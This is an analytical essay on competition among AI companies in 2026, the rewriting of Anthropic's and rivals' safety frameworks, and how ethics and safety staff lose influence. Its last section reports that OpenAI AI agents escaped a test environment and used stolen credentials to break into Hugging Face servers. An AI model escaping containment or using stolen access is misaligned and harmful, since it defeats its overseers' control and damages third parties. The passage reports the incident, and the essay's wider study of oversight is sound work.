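Several companies currently share the AI market, whereas the 2013 model assumes a winner-takes-all race in which only one team builds the first AI. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, put Anthropic's annualised revenue at $81 billion in November 2026 and OpenAI's at about $70 billion. Different companies also lead at different tasks. In October, the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis (2026) tested leading models on nine sets of tasks, and five companies each had a model that came first on at least one.

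Coming second can even be an advantage because, as Askell and colleagues noted, later entrants can build on the leader's research and learn from its mistakes. They also thought AI development might be a race to stay ahead rather than to reach a finish line. Companies in such a race would still feel pressure to hurry, especially when they are close together, but losing any one round would hurt a company less. The winner-takes-all assumption would fit much better if one company's AI suddenly improved so much that nobody else could catch up.

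Some safety work makes a better product. Businesses will pay for a model that follows instructions and does not invent facts, so a company that neglects reliability can lose sales. Still, it is common to assume that safety slows a company down. *To regulate or not* (2019) presents another model of an AI race, in which developers that follow safety procedures pay more and move more slowly.

But customers can reward only the safety they can see, and popular rankings give it little weight. A model's ability to avoid false answers counts for 5% of Artificial Analysis' main index. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra came second in November with a hallucination rate of 59%, meaning that it guessed 59% of the time when it did not know the answer. Customers also have little reason to pay for safeguards that mainly protect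 other people, such as filters that block requests about biological weapons. The assumption is therefore most accurate for the severe risks that frontier safety frameworks cover.

Liability can restore some of the incentive to be careful. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) notes that a disaster in the 2013 model hurts every team equally. In court, the company that caused the harm pays, so it has a reason to be careful even if its rivals are not. OpenAI and Character.AI, for example, introduced stricter protections after the lawsuits over teenagers' deaths. Askell and colleagues suggested that liability and regulation are the main reasons drug companies do not race to the bottom on safety. They expected liability to work less well when harm from AI is hard to trace to one company or too large for the company to pay for.

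Treating each company as a single agent leaves out that the people in it want different things, and that employees often care about more than profit. Employee pressure led Google to leave Project Maven, a decision that profit alone might not have justified, but such pressure did not stop the company's 2026 Pentagon deal. To study a bad scenario, Askell and colleagues assumed that companies were driven purely by profit, though they did not believe this was accurate. They warned that the assumption could become self-fulfilling if companies came to expect the worst of each other.

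### How close the competition is

In all of these models, the gaps between companies matter, and in late 2026 those at the top are small. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scores 65 on Artificial Analysis' main index, according to *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)*. In mid-November, OpenAI's best model scored 62 and Google's scored 60. Parekh reported that Anthropic and OpenAI were tied at about 174 on a separate index from the research group Epoch AI.

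Companies' rankings also change quickly. Google's best score on Artificial Analysis' index rose from 50 to 60 in the three weeks before 17 November. In August, SpaceX's Grok 4.6 roughly matched the OpenAI model then near the top, after SpaceX had long been stuck in the second tier, according to Axios' *Musk and Zuck make AI comebacks* (2026). A six-week delay, like the one Anthropic announced in November, is long enough for a company to lose its lead.

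Users may barely notice the differences between leading companies' models. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) compared models using ratings based on people's votes between pairs of answers. In March, the top four companies were Anthropic, xAI, Google and OpenAI, with only 22 points between first and fourth. Under the standard chess rating formula, people would prefer Anthropic's model to OpenAI's about 53% of the time. China's Alibaba and DeepSeek were 54 and 79 points behind Anthropic, so their models would beat Anthropic's roughly four times in ten.

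Open-weight models, which anyone can download, add to the pressure because users can often remove their safeguards. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures their lag by how long ago the best public closed models reached the same scores. On 3 December, the best open-weight model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, and the best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Amodei has argued that a country can slow down only as far as its lead allows, and by Raschka's measure the American lead over China is about three months.

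Other estimates vary with the method:

- Epoch AI found an average gap of four months between open-weight and closed models since January 2026.
- Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) put the gap at about 4.4 months, based on the length of the tasks that models can complete.
- Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, found a longer gap in cybersecurity.
- *How far behind are open models?*, an undated analysis of 17 benchmarks, estimated a gap of four to six months on public tests but eight to ten months on private ones.

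The difference between public and private test results may arise because developers can tune their models to questions they have seen. Artificial Analysis found a similar pattern in October 2026. When it moved most of its index to private tests or hidden answers and replaced several benchmarks, the gap between the best open-weight model and the leader grew from 3 points to 12. Companies that cite public scores to argue that rivals are right behind them may be overstating the competitive pressure.

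Unreleased models make the true gaps between companies harder to judge. Raschka cautioned that companies may have reached these scores earlier in private, and Parekh reported that OpenAI had an internal model that predicted text better than anything it had released. A company deciding whether it can wait has to guess how capable its rivals' unreleased models are.

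## How safety frameworks are rewritten

AI companies write their own safety frameworks and can change them. Anthropic issued nine versions of its Responsible Scaling Policy between September 2023 and July 2026, and it keeps the old ones online, so anyone can compare them. Some of the most important changes concern what Anthropic will do if its rivals are less careful. Anthropic and several other AI companies have a competitor clause, a provision that makes a company's safeguards depend on what rival developers do.

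### The pause commitment and its exceptions

Anthropic's 2023 pause commitment had an exception from the start, though ordinary commercial competition would have fallen far short of meeting it. Williams and Freund quote the original wording, under which Anthropic might loosen its own restrictions in an "extreme emergency". The example was a case in which a "clearly bad actor" was developing AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent, and AI could help with the defence.

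Version 2.0, which took effect in October 2024, kept the pause commitment but greatly broadened the exception. Anthropic could now lower its safeguards if another developer passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's capability thresholds without equivalent protections. The other developer no longer had to be a bad actor, so a direct competitor could trigger the exception. If Anthropic lowered its safeguards, it would invest significantly in making the case for regulation to the US government.

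Anthropic also gave itself more discretion over testing. The first policy specified tests in advance, whereas version 2.0 required Anthropic to make a case that each model was far enough from the thresholds. A model that could copy itself and operate independently would automatically have triggered stricter safeguards under the first policy, but under version 2.0 it would only prompt more tests and faster preparation. In version 2.1, from March 2025, Anthropic dropped a promise to define the tests for the next safety level before it built models at the current one.

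Anthropic had practical reasons for these changes. Its best tests changed often, and nobody could say with confidence how large a safety margin to leave between a model and a threshold. But the changes made it harder for outsiders to say that Anthropic had broken a rule, because more of the policy depended on the company's own judgement.

### The split in version 3.0

In February 2026, Anthropic divided its safeguards into two lists. One contains the measures it plans to take whatever other companies do. The other contains recommendations for the whole industry, and *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) warns that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". The table summarises both lists.

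| Capability threshold | What Anthropic plans to do on its own | What it recommends for all frontier developers |
|---|---|---|
| Helping people with basic training make known types of chemical or biological weapon | Maintain or improve its ASL-3 protections | Make a strong argument that individuals and small teams will not become much more likely to cause a catastrophe |
| Helping more expert teams make new types of weapon | Apply protections at least as strong as ASL-3 to more uses, and advise policymakers | Make a similar argument about well-resourced attackers, which would probably require RAND Level 4 security |
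| Having opportunities for high-stakes sabotage | Describe the models, monitoring and risks in its Risk Reports | Make a strong argument that AI systems will not carry out sabotage that makes a later catastrophe much more likely |
| Automating or dramatically speeding up research, including AI research | Pursue ambitious security projects, log all critical AI development, assess models' behaviour, improve its red-teaming and publish externally reviewed Risk Reports | Make a strong argument that state-backed attackers, malicious insiders and the AI systems themselves will not cause a catastrophe |

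Anthropic expects to meet the industry standard itself for known weapons and sabotage. Its own commitments differ most from that standard for new weapons and automated research, where the standard would probably require RAND Level 4 security. RAND, an American research organisation, grades the protection of model weights from 1 to 5, and Level 4 would protect them from theft by state-level adversaries. Anthropic's earlier policy committed the company to a similar standard.

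Anthropic justified the change partly by saying that one company might be unable to implement some of the stronger safeguards alone. Its example was RAND Level 5, which RAND described as "currently not possible". However, the standard that Anthropic moved to the industry list was Level 4. Level 4 could still be too expensive for a company acting alone, but RAND's statement about Level 5 does not establish that.

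Anthropic also added Risk Reports and a Frontier Safety Roadmap. The reports explain its decisions to go ahead, and also cover some models that it uses only internally. The roadmap lists goals for security, safeguards, policy and alignment (making models behave as their developers intend). The goals are not binding, but Anthropic promises to grade its progress in public.

### When Anthropic still promises to wait

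Version 3.0 did not remove every promise to delay. An appendix on competitors describes two situations in which Anthropic will hold back a "highly capable" model, meaning one that has crossed the threshold for automated research:

- **Anthropic has a clear lead.** If it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will delay development and release until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. The obligation ends if it no longer believes its lead is significant.
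- **Every competitor is careful.** If it has strong evidence that all competitors with such models have contained the risk, it will delay until its own safeguards are at least as good as theirs.

Neither promise applies when the race is close and even one rival is careless. Anthropic would be under the most pressure to cut corners in that situation, and the leading companies' models were close in capability in late 2026. The evidence requirements narrow the promises further, because companies keep their best models private for a while, so Anthropic will rarely have clear evidence that nobody is about to catch up.

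Williams and Freund point out that the rewrite reversed Anthropic's starting point. Under version 2.0, Anthropic started with strong safeguards and could lower them if rivals did not match them. Under version 3.0, it starts with weaker safeguards and will strengthen them if its rivals do the same or if it has a clear lead. The two rules would produce the same result if Anthropic knew everything about its competitors, but it often knows little, so the starting point will determine how strong its safeguards are in many cases.

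### Later revisions

Anthropic made four smaller revisions in the next five months:

- **Version 3.1 (2 April)** made clear that Anthropic could pause even when its policy did not require it. The appendix now includes a statement that Anthropic "would strongly consider pausing" in other cases, which falls well short of a promise to do so.
- **Version 3.2 (29 April)** gave the Long-Term Benefit Trust the power to request an outside review of a Risk Report and to approve the reviewers.
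- **Version 3.3 (26 May)** changed the threshold for new chemical and biological weapons. A model must now be able to replace one of a small number of leading specialists, rather than just significantly help a team. However, the weapon need only be capable of harm comparable to COVID-19, whereas before it had to be far worse.
- **Version 3.4 (8 July)** required Anthropic to disclose when it had removed information from the public version of a Risk Report. It also reduced the number of employees guaranteed to see the complete text, from all staff with regular clearance to at least 200.

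These changes had mixed effects. Version 3.2 strengthened outside scrutiny, for example, while version 3.4 increased transparency for the public but reduced it for employees. When Anthropic updated its policy page on 2 December, it left version 3.4 in force.

Anthropic had also revised the Roadmap by April, replacing its goal of launching ambitious security projects, which it had met, with more detailed goals for the projects themselves. In October it completed a harder goal almost three months early, according to its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026). It had built an automated system for finding ways around its biological weapons filters and compared the results with those of outside bug bounty participants. So the Roadmap has led to at least some measurable work, although Anthropic set the goals and judged whether it had met them.

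### The threshold for automated research

Anthropic had particular trouble defining when AI was speeding up AI research enough to be dangerous. Version 2.1 of its safety framework had two thresholds. A model reached the lower one if it could fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher at Anthropic, and the higher one if it could dramatically accelerate AI progress. If a model crossed the lower threshold, Anthropic had to explain how it had brought the risk from models with harmful goals down to an acceptable level.

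Two weeks after Anthropic struggled to rule out that Claude Opus 4.6 had crossed the lower threshold, Version 3.0 removed that threshold and kept only the higher one. A promise is least useful if the company can remove it just as it is about to apply, though the timing does not prove that Anthropic was trying to avoid the obligation.

The remaining threshold requires progress to go twice as fast as it would without significant help from AI. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) illustrates this with a year in which computing power and the efficiency of algorithms each improve threefold, for a combined ninefold improvement. At twice that rate, two years of progress would fit into one, for an 81-fold improvement (9 × 9).

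Anthropic revised the definition in both version 3.1 and version 3.4. The latest version also excludes cases where AI greatly speeds up research but other factors slow it equally, leaving overall progress steady. Anthropic reasons that the threshold should detect the start of runaway self-improvement, which steady progress does not indicate.

By November, Anthropic was close enough to the threshold for these details to matter. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but concluded that they might already have crossed the threshold. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, reports that Anthropic had estimated the acceleration at less than a factor of 2, while METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from the company's private figures. Most of the relevant researchers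 at both organisations leaned towards thinking the models had not crossed the threshold in July. Cotra (2026), who works at METR but was not involved in its investigation, disagreed in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, and read the published findings as showing that Anthropic had already crossed it.

On 10 November, Anthropic stated in a filing for its stock market listing that it had met the threshold. Zinner found no separate announcement on its news or policy pages. Anthropic based the decision on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed in current models. This is cautious, since a company that waits for proof of acceleration may notice it too late, but it also makes the decision hard for outsiders to check. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses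 that Anthropic removed most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative, to avoid helping other developers.

Under the old policy, Anthropic would have had to pause or use its competitor clause if the required safeguards were not in place at this point. Under the new policy, meeting the threshold commits it to the security projects, logging, testing and reports in the table above. It has to delay only if one of the two situations in the appendix applies.

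### Competitor clauses at other companies

OpenAI added a competitor clause to its Preparedness Framework in April 2025, ten months before Anthropic's rewrite. OpenAI may relax its safeguards if another developer builds or releases a highly dangerous system without comparable protections. The clause has four conditions:

1. OpenAI must rigorously confirm that this has happened.
2. It must judge that relaxing its safeguards would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.
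3. It must publicly acknowledge the change.
4. It must keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's, and share information to support that claim.

OpenAI's rule is stricter than the one in Anthropic's version 2.0 in two ways. Anthropic could relax its safeguards when a rival was about to cross a threshold, but OpenAI has to wait until the rival has built the system. OpenAI also has to keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's, which stops it from copying the worst in the industry. The second condition is the weakest of the four. Once one dangerous system is available, each additional one may seem to add little risk, so every company could use the same reasoning to relax its safeguards a little.

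Google DeepMind took an approach much like Anthropic's, but a year earlier. In its February 2025 framework, it recommended some safeguards for the industry as a whole, because they would do little good if only one company adopted them. It warned that its own adoption might depend on whether others adopted them too. The framework has no list of conditions like OpenAI's, so it would be harder for outsiders to tell whether Google DeepMind was using the provision properly.

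Meta's framework from the same month also depended on competitors, though less obviously. Its highest risk threshold covered models that would "uniquely" enable a catastrophic scenario. If a rival's model already enabled the same scenario, Meta's model would be less likely to meet that threshold, and Meta would not need to invoke an exception.

The framework that xAI published in August 2025 relied partly on numerical targets, such as a dishonesty rate below 50% on a test called MASK. An advantage of fixed targets is that they do not change when a competitor weakens its safeguards. However, a model that was dishonest almost half the time would meet this one, and xAI could change it at any time.

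Anthropic's rewrite therefore brought it closer to its competitors. The company gave up an unusually clear commitment to pause, which may be one reason its change attracted more attention than its competitors' clauses did.

### Which protections became weaker

Williams and Freund found that version 3.0 of Anthropic's framework lowered none of the safeguards already in place, although critics sometimes describe the rewrite as if it had removed them. The ASL-3 protections remained, and Anthropic promised to maintain or improve them regardless of what competitors did.

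In May 2025, Anthropic weakened the ASL-3 security standard in version 2.2 of its Responsible Scaling Policy. The standard no longer had to protect against sophisticated insiders, such as employees with the skill and access to steal a model. Previously, it had excluded only highly sophisticated insiders controlled by a state. Anthropic argued that the main biological danger came from large numbers of people misusing an unprotected model, and that the few employees who might be able to steal one added little to that danger. That may be right, but Anthropic made the change in the same month it activated ASL-3, just before the standard was due to apply.

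In February 2026, Anthropic greatly weakened the future obligations in its safety policy. It made Level 4 security a recommendation and stopped specifying safeguards two levels ahead. It also dropped the requirement to make a case for safety at the lower research threshold. It removed radiological and nuclear risks from the policy, along with references to hacking, which the old version had listed only as a subject for further assessment.

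Removing hacking from the framework looks odd in hindsight, since Anthropic delayed a model in November 2026 to strengthen its safeguards against hacking. None of the thresholds in version 3.4 specifically covers hacking. The delay counts in the company's favour because its written rules did not require it, but for the same reason customers and governments cannot rely on the company to be as cautious again.

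Anthropic replaced some of its firm obligations with transparency. A Risk Report can reveal that Anthropic considers a danger unacceptable across the industry, and readers can ask why the company is going ahead. But Williams and Freund doubt that such a report would cause the same public reaction as a broken promise to pause. They also note that Anthropic still sets its own goals and generally decides what to leave out of its reports.

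### How binding the old promise was

Holden Karnofsky, who led the development of version 3.0, defended it in a personal post, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, on the day of its release. He pointed out that Anthropic had always been able to revise the policy and had warned that it might abandon key commitments if other developers did not adopt similar ones. But he accepted that readers could easily have thought Anthropic was "binding ourselves to the mast".

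Karnofsky is right about the text, at least from version 2.0 onwards. But the broader exception was in a footnote, and Anthropic did little to draw attention to it. The policy's changelog describes eleven notable changes in version 2.0, but not the new exception. The same entry describes Anthropic as "maintaining our commitment not to train or deploy models" without adequate safeguards, and doesn't mention that the commitment depended on competitors. Someone who read only the changelog would have thought the promise was firmer than it was.

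Williams and Freund similarly conclude that Anthropic gave the impression that the pause was binding and failed to correct it. They add that some people still think the old commitment was stronger than the company now suggests. Both views are partly right, because the 2023 exception was very narrow but the 2024 one was broader. Someone who joined Anthropic or praised its policy in 2023 had good reason to think it would pause under ordinary competitive pressure.

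The defence that little had changed is also hard to reconcile with Karnofsky's own description of the rewrite. Williams and Freund report that he called the biggest change in version 3.0 the move away from implied promises to pause.

### Whether the change was justified

Anthropic's main argument is the collective action problem, and it added that pausing alone could reduce its ability to do safety research. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, similarly told TIME when the new policy came out that stopping while competitors raced ahead would not help anyone.

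Anthropic gave two further reasons in its announcement. It had hoped that crossing a threshold would provide clear evidence to persuade other companies and governments to act, but the test results were too ambiguous. It had also expected governments to be helping by the time the most demanding safeguards became necessary, but American politics had instead shifted towards competitiveness and growth.

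These are predictions about a situation that, according to both version 3.0 and version 3.4, "has not yet arisen". Up to February 2026, the policy had worked reasonably well on its own terms, as Anthropic had introduced ASL-3 on its own and at what it called a reasonable cost. Anthropic gave up the pause commitment because it expected to face an impossible choice, although no pause had left it behind its competitors.

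There is still a case for changing the rules early. As a model gets closer to a threshold, a company is more tempted to decide that the model has not crossed it. Changing the rules at that point would also look worse and give outsiders less time to respond.

Williams and Freund reached their mixed verdict by comparing three options. Anthropic could have kept the promise and paused, which by its own reasoning would have meant falling behind. It could have kept the promise and used the exception, which would have tempted it to understate the risk its own models added. Or it could drop the promise and explain why, which they thought was the best option.

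Their argument depends on Anthropic having been unlikely to pause anyway. If there was a real chance that it would pause, the old promise was more valuable than they suggest. By their own account, a pause would have been a credible sign that the danger was serious, and might have prompted governments or other companies to act. The third option also leaves the temptation to downplay risk. With approval from its board and the Trust, Anthropic can still justify going ahead mainly by arguing that its models add little to the danger from everyone else's.

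They also thought that Anthropic could have made more promises that did not depend on its rivals, such as guaranteeing a minimum number of staff for its safety goals or requiring board approval to release models above a certain level of ability. A company could keep such promises without falling behind in the race, so the collective action problem does not explain why Anthropic did not make them. Anthropic has done more about their complaint that it was not pushing hard enough for regulation. Its October Roadmap included a plan to publish a policy framework on the pace of AI development by 15 January 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026).

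Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, was more critical. He credited Anthropic with announcing the change openly, but argued that the company had broken promises that others had relied on. He expected this to make it harder for AI companies and governments to trust each other's commitments. Losing that trust would do serious harm if the competition resembles a stag hunt, where cooperation depends on trust.

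The dispute returned in November 2026, shortly before Anthropic's shares began trading. The Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, organised a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company". The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026) reports that the signatories accused the company of warning about self-improving AI while racing to build it first. The organisers also cited Anthropic's decision to drop the pause commitment. They counted more than 1,000 signatures within a week, including those of the computer scientist Judea Pearl and the psychologist Steven Pinker.

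The signatories included both safety researchers and people who want AI development to go faster, so their number is better evidence of distrust in Anthropic than of support for any particular alternative. The accusation about self-improving AI has some basis in the company's own documents, because Anthropic had announced eight days earlier that it had met its threshold for automated research.

The release delay Anthropic announced twelve days after the statement was real restraint, but it addressed only part of the criticism, because AI can speed up AI research inside a company whether or not the public has access to the latest model.

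## How safety and ethics staff lose influence over decisions

A safety framework or a set of principles matters only if somebody at the company can use it to change a decision. Large AI companies employ people to do this, under titles such as responsible AI, trust and safety, or alignment. In interviews, many of them say that their colleagues support their aims but that the company gives them little power to change or delay a product.

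### Four concepts for weak oversight

Researchers use four overlapping concepts to explain how a company can have ethics staff and rules that change little.

Decoupling is the oldest explanation. Meyer and Rowan (1977), in *Formal Structure as Myth and Ceremony*, argued that organisations adopt the formal structures society expects of them but keep their daily work separate. Hospitals, for example, try to ignore information on cure rates. The separation helps an organisation keep outside support without disrupting its work, and it doesn't require anyone to lie. Ali, Christin and colleagues (2023), in *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics*, applied the idea to technology companies. A company could decouple by skipping the ethics reviews it promised, or by holding every review without ever changing a product.

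Tenbrunsel and Messick's *Ethical Fading* (2004) describes how people deceive themselves until they no longer see the moral side of a decision. Euphemisms make this easier, as does a gradual slide from small compromises to larger ones.

Ethics washing means using ethical language or structures mainly to look responsible, without changing conduct. *From Ethics Washing to Ethics Bashing* (Bietti, 2020) links the term to "shallow appearances of ethical behavior" and to companies' efforts to regulate themselves.

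*Ethics Suppression in AI Development* (Frimpong, 2026) introduces the term "ethics suppression" for oversight that formally exists but has little effect on decisions. In such cases, the company's commitment may be sincere, but competition leaves the people responsible for it with too little authority or time.

| Concept | What goes wrong | Evidence that would show it |
|---|---|---|
| Decoupling | Policy and daily work go separate ways | Records of what teams did, and what resulted, compared with the policy |
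| Ethical fading | Decision-makers stop noticing that a choice has a moral side | Notes or interviews in which nobody saw an ethical question in a decision that clearly raised one |
| Ethics washing | The company wants to look responsible without changing | Internal messages about publicity, or a programme with no budget or powers |
| Ethics suppression | Staff raise concerns but cannot affect the decision | A log of objections and their outcomes, before and after competition intensified |

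Readers cannot tell from public statements which of these explanations applies, because a company could publish the same principles in all four cases. Interviews can also be ambiguous. Ali and colleagues spoke to a director at a large technology company who said he had never needed to consult its fairness team, because the company was well managed and ethical issues rarely came up. But academics had repeatedly criticised the company for racial bias in its algorithms. The director may not have seen the problem, which would be ethical fading, or he may not have wanted to admit it to a researcher.

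### What ethics staff say in interviews

*Owning Ethics* (Metcalf, Moss and boyd, 2019) draws on interviews with 17 people who worked on ethics at companies with more than 1,000 employees, and on fieldwork in the industry. Ali and colleagues interviewed 25 people, most of them current or former ethics workers, and spent about 40 hours observing talks, conferences and webinars. *Minimum Viable Ethics* (Ahlawat, Winecoff and Mayer, 2024) draws on interviews with 26 people in the United States who had recently worked on AI ethics at technology companies.

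All three studies describe staff who depend heavily on persuasion. Product managers control the schedule and much of the money, so an ethics worker who wants a better dataset may have to ask the product team to pay for it. One person Ali and colleagues interviewed would find out who had the most influence on a team and make sure they attended when he presented his results.

Ahlawat and colleagues found that ethics staff could push changes through by citing regulation or by presenting an ethical problem as a product defect. An interviewee in Ali and colleagues' study very rarely used the words "fairness" or "ethics" and told teams she was there to help them make a better product.

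When staff present ethical concerns as legal risks or product defects, a concern that involves neither is hard to express and tends to get lost. Ahlawat and colleagues call the result "minimum viable ethics". Avoiding moral language may also encourage the ethical fading that Tenbrunsel and Messick describe, since colleagues can fix a defect without considering why it mattered.

The largest body of evidence comes from *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026), which reviews 161 studies published between 2019 and August 2025. More than 120 of the studies mention that companies often give responsible AI work a lower priority than other AI development. Leaders frequently resist staff proposals that would cost money or delay a launch. Startups find it harder than large companies to support responsible AI work.

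The review also found progress. Studies from before 2022 found that many practitioners had never heard of tools for testing whether a model treats groups fairly, while more recent studies describe practitioners using and adapting them. Some companies have turned voluntary guidelines into compulsory checklists and internal audits. Ethics staff may therefore be gaining tools and formal roles even where they still lack authority.

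The figure of 120 counts studies, not companies, so it does not mean that three-quarters of companies neglect the work. Most of the studies relied on interviews, and only two included controlled experiments. The review's nine authors, five of whom work at Microsoft Research, note that frontier AI companies still need more study.

It is also hard to know how well interviewees represent their colleagues. Ali and colleagues contacted more than 150 people to get 25 interviews, and many declined because of non-disclosure agreements or legal advice. People with a grievance may be more willing to talk, but those who know of the most serious problems may be the least free to do so. Research can also miss cases where an ethics team stopped a harmful product because, as Metcalf and colleagues point out, companies rarely discuss products they decided not to launch.

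### Frimpong's five mechanisms

Frimpong proposes five ways that oversight loses its effect, based on public documents about Google, OpenAI, Meta and Microsoft. Frimpong chose these companies partly because they had attracted controversy. Interviews and news reports support some of the five ways better than others.

Staff may have too little power to escalate a concern. A former ethics worker told Ali and colleagues that sometimes no vice-president was willing to back the team when it got in the way of a product launch. The account is first-hand, but the worker and the company are anonymous, so readers can't check it against a particular launch.

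Faster development also leaves less time for review. Ali and colleagues found that product teams often consulted the study's participants after training a model, when fixing a problem meant rushing to meet the deadline. Deng and colleagues cite studies from 2024 and 2025 in which time pressure limited staff to superficial checks for bias.

Commercial priorities can decide who has to prove their case. One of Ali and colleagues' interviewees had been an intern at a company that depended on keeping users engaged. To justify slowing harmful activity, his team had to show that leaving it alone would lose the company more money. He never saw evidence that strong while he was there, so the company kept pursuing engagement by default. Frimpong's example is Meta's rapid release of its Llama models, but Frimpong does not identify a release that went ahead despite staff objections, so the example shows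 what Meta wanted but not how it treated objections.

When responsibility is scattered, it is unclear who can settle a dispute. Frimpong points to Google, which divided ethical oversight between engineering, policy, legal, product and research teams, but does not name a decision that went wrong as a result. Ali and colleagues describe an intern who had three bosses in three months and could not find out what earlier projects had already tried. In March 2023, Platformer reported that Microsoft had eliminated its ethics and society team, which had shrunk from about 30 people in 2020 to seven. Microsoft replied that it still had an Office of Responsible AI and had put more people to work on the subject across its product teams. Spreading staff across product teams may help them reach more products, but it can leave nobody senior enough to stop a product.

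The last mechanism is visibility without authority, in which a company has a prominent oversight body that lacks real power. Frimpong concedes that conflict at Microsoft is "less visible" than at Google or OpenAI. However, The New York Times reported in June 2024 that Microsoft had tested an early version of GPT-4 in Bing in India before its joint safety board with OpenAI had reviewed the test. The test was small, but the board had no chance to protect the people affected. Microsoft first denied using the model, then confirmed the report.

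It is less clear that competition caused these problems. Metcalf and colleagues heard many of the same complaints by 2019, more than three years before ChatGPT's release intensified the race. One executive already worried that following rules that "kind of don't even exist" would put the company at a disadvantage. Competition may well have made matters worse since then. But to show that ethics staff lost influence, rather than never having had much, a study would need to compare how the same company handled objections before and after ChatGPT's release.

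### Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell at Google

In 2020, Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell jointly led Google's Ethical AI team. Gebru co-wrote a paper on the dangers of large language models, including their energy use and the biases they learn from text. Google asked her to withdraw the paper or remove the names of Google employees from it. She asked the company who had made the decision and why, and offered to agree on a leaving date if it would not meet her conditions.

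In December, Google told Gebru that it accepted her resignation with immediate effect. Gebru says she did not resign and that Google fired her. Jeff Dean, who led Google's AI research, said the team had submitted the paper for internal review one day before its deadline instead of the required two weeks. He also said the paper ignored research on how to reduce the harms it described. Google also objected to an email in which Gebru had criticised its diversity efforts to a group of colleagues. Some of those colleagues replied that Google did not normally enforce the two-week rule.

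Google dismissed Mitchell in February 2021. She had used a script to search her work emails for evidence of how the company had treated Gebru. Google accused her of moving confidential documents and other employees' private data outside the company. Mitchell said she had been trying to raise concerns about discrimination and Gebru's departure.

Frimpong treats the two departures as a sign that Google's ethics structures had lost influence. The departures are better evidence about Google's tolerance of criticism, because the original dispute was over a research paper rather than a product. The most useful missing evidence is how Google treated other papers submitted late for review. If it approved late papers that were less critical, its review process was suppressing criticism, even though the deadline rule was reasonable.

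### OpenAI's promise of computing power

In July 2023, OpenAI set up a Superalignment team to find ways of controlling AI systems much more intelligent than people. OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike led the team. The company promised to devote 20% of the computing power it had secured by then to this work over four years.

Both leaders left in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team and moved its work to other research groups. Leike wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" and that his team had sometimes struggled to get computing power. Fortune then reported, citing people familiar with the team, that it never received close to 20% and that OpenAI repeatedly turned down its requests.

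Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, agreed with Leike that the company had much more to do and said it was committed to doing it. Greg Brockman, its president, wrote that OpenAI was willing to delay releases to meet its safety standards. Sutskever did not publicly join Leike's criticism, and said on leaving that he was confident the company would build safe AI.

OpenAI promised the team 20% of the computing power it had secured by July 2023, to be delivered over four years. These terms make it hard to prove that OpenAI broke the promise, because it could have planned to provide most of the computing power later. The promised amount would also become a smaller share of the total as the company grew. But the team no longer exists, so it cannot use the remainder. A promise of resources could have been among the easiest to verify, because a company can measure how much computing power each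 team uses, but OpenAI gave outsiders no running total to check.

### Shorter tests and late documents

The Washington Post reported in July 2024 that OpenAI had squeezed safety tests for its GPT-4o model into about a week to meet a launch date. The company had invited staff to a launch party before the tests were complete. OpenAI acknowledged that the launch had been stressful but denied cutting corners on safety.

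In April 2025, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI was giving some staff and outside testers only days to examine new models, compared with several months for GPT-4. OpenAI said it had made testing more efficient, partly through automation, and was confident it had tested the models thoroughly for catastrophic risks.

Automated tests can cover much more in a day than a person can, so a shorter testing period does not necessarily mean a worse test. But automated tests mainly detect problems that someone has thought to test for. A person who had tested GPT-4 told the Financial Times that some of its dangerous abilities were discovered only two months into testing. Outsiders would need to know what faster testing misses to judge whether it is good enough, and that requires at least some longer tests for comparison.

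Companies can also publish safety documents after the public has access to a model. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and published its first safety documentation about three weeks later, saying the original release was experimental. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April without a separate safety report, saying it was not a frontier model. Both companies had agreed in 2023 to publish reports on significant new models, but labels such as "experimental" let a company argue that a report is not yet due. Late publication stops outsiders from raising a problem before people start using the model, though it does not show that internal testing was late.

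### OpenAI's dismissals in October 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI revealed that a group of its AI agents had escaped from a test environment and used stolen credentials to break into servers at Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. OpenAI brought in METR to investigate, and METR published a detailed report in late August. By 9 October, OpenAI had fired three safety researchers: Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni.

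ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) gives both accounts of the dismissals. OpenAI said an investigation had found that the three "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information", which it called a breach of trust. It said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", but gave no further details.

Korbak said the company told him he was fired for how he communicated with METR. He replied that talking to METR was his job. According to the researchers' letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups, Balesni had been working with other companies on keeping AI systems monitorable, and had removed sensitive details from material before sharing it. Balesni believes the company fired them for putting safety ahead of its short-term interests. The researchers also warned in the letter that the company's messages about the dismissals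 had discouraged open disagreement about safety.

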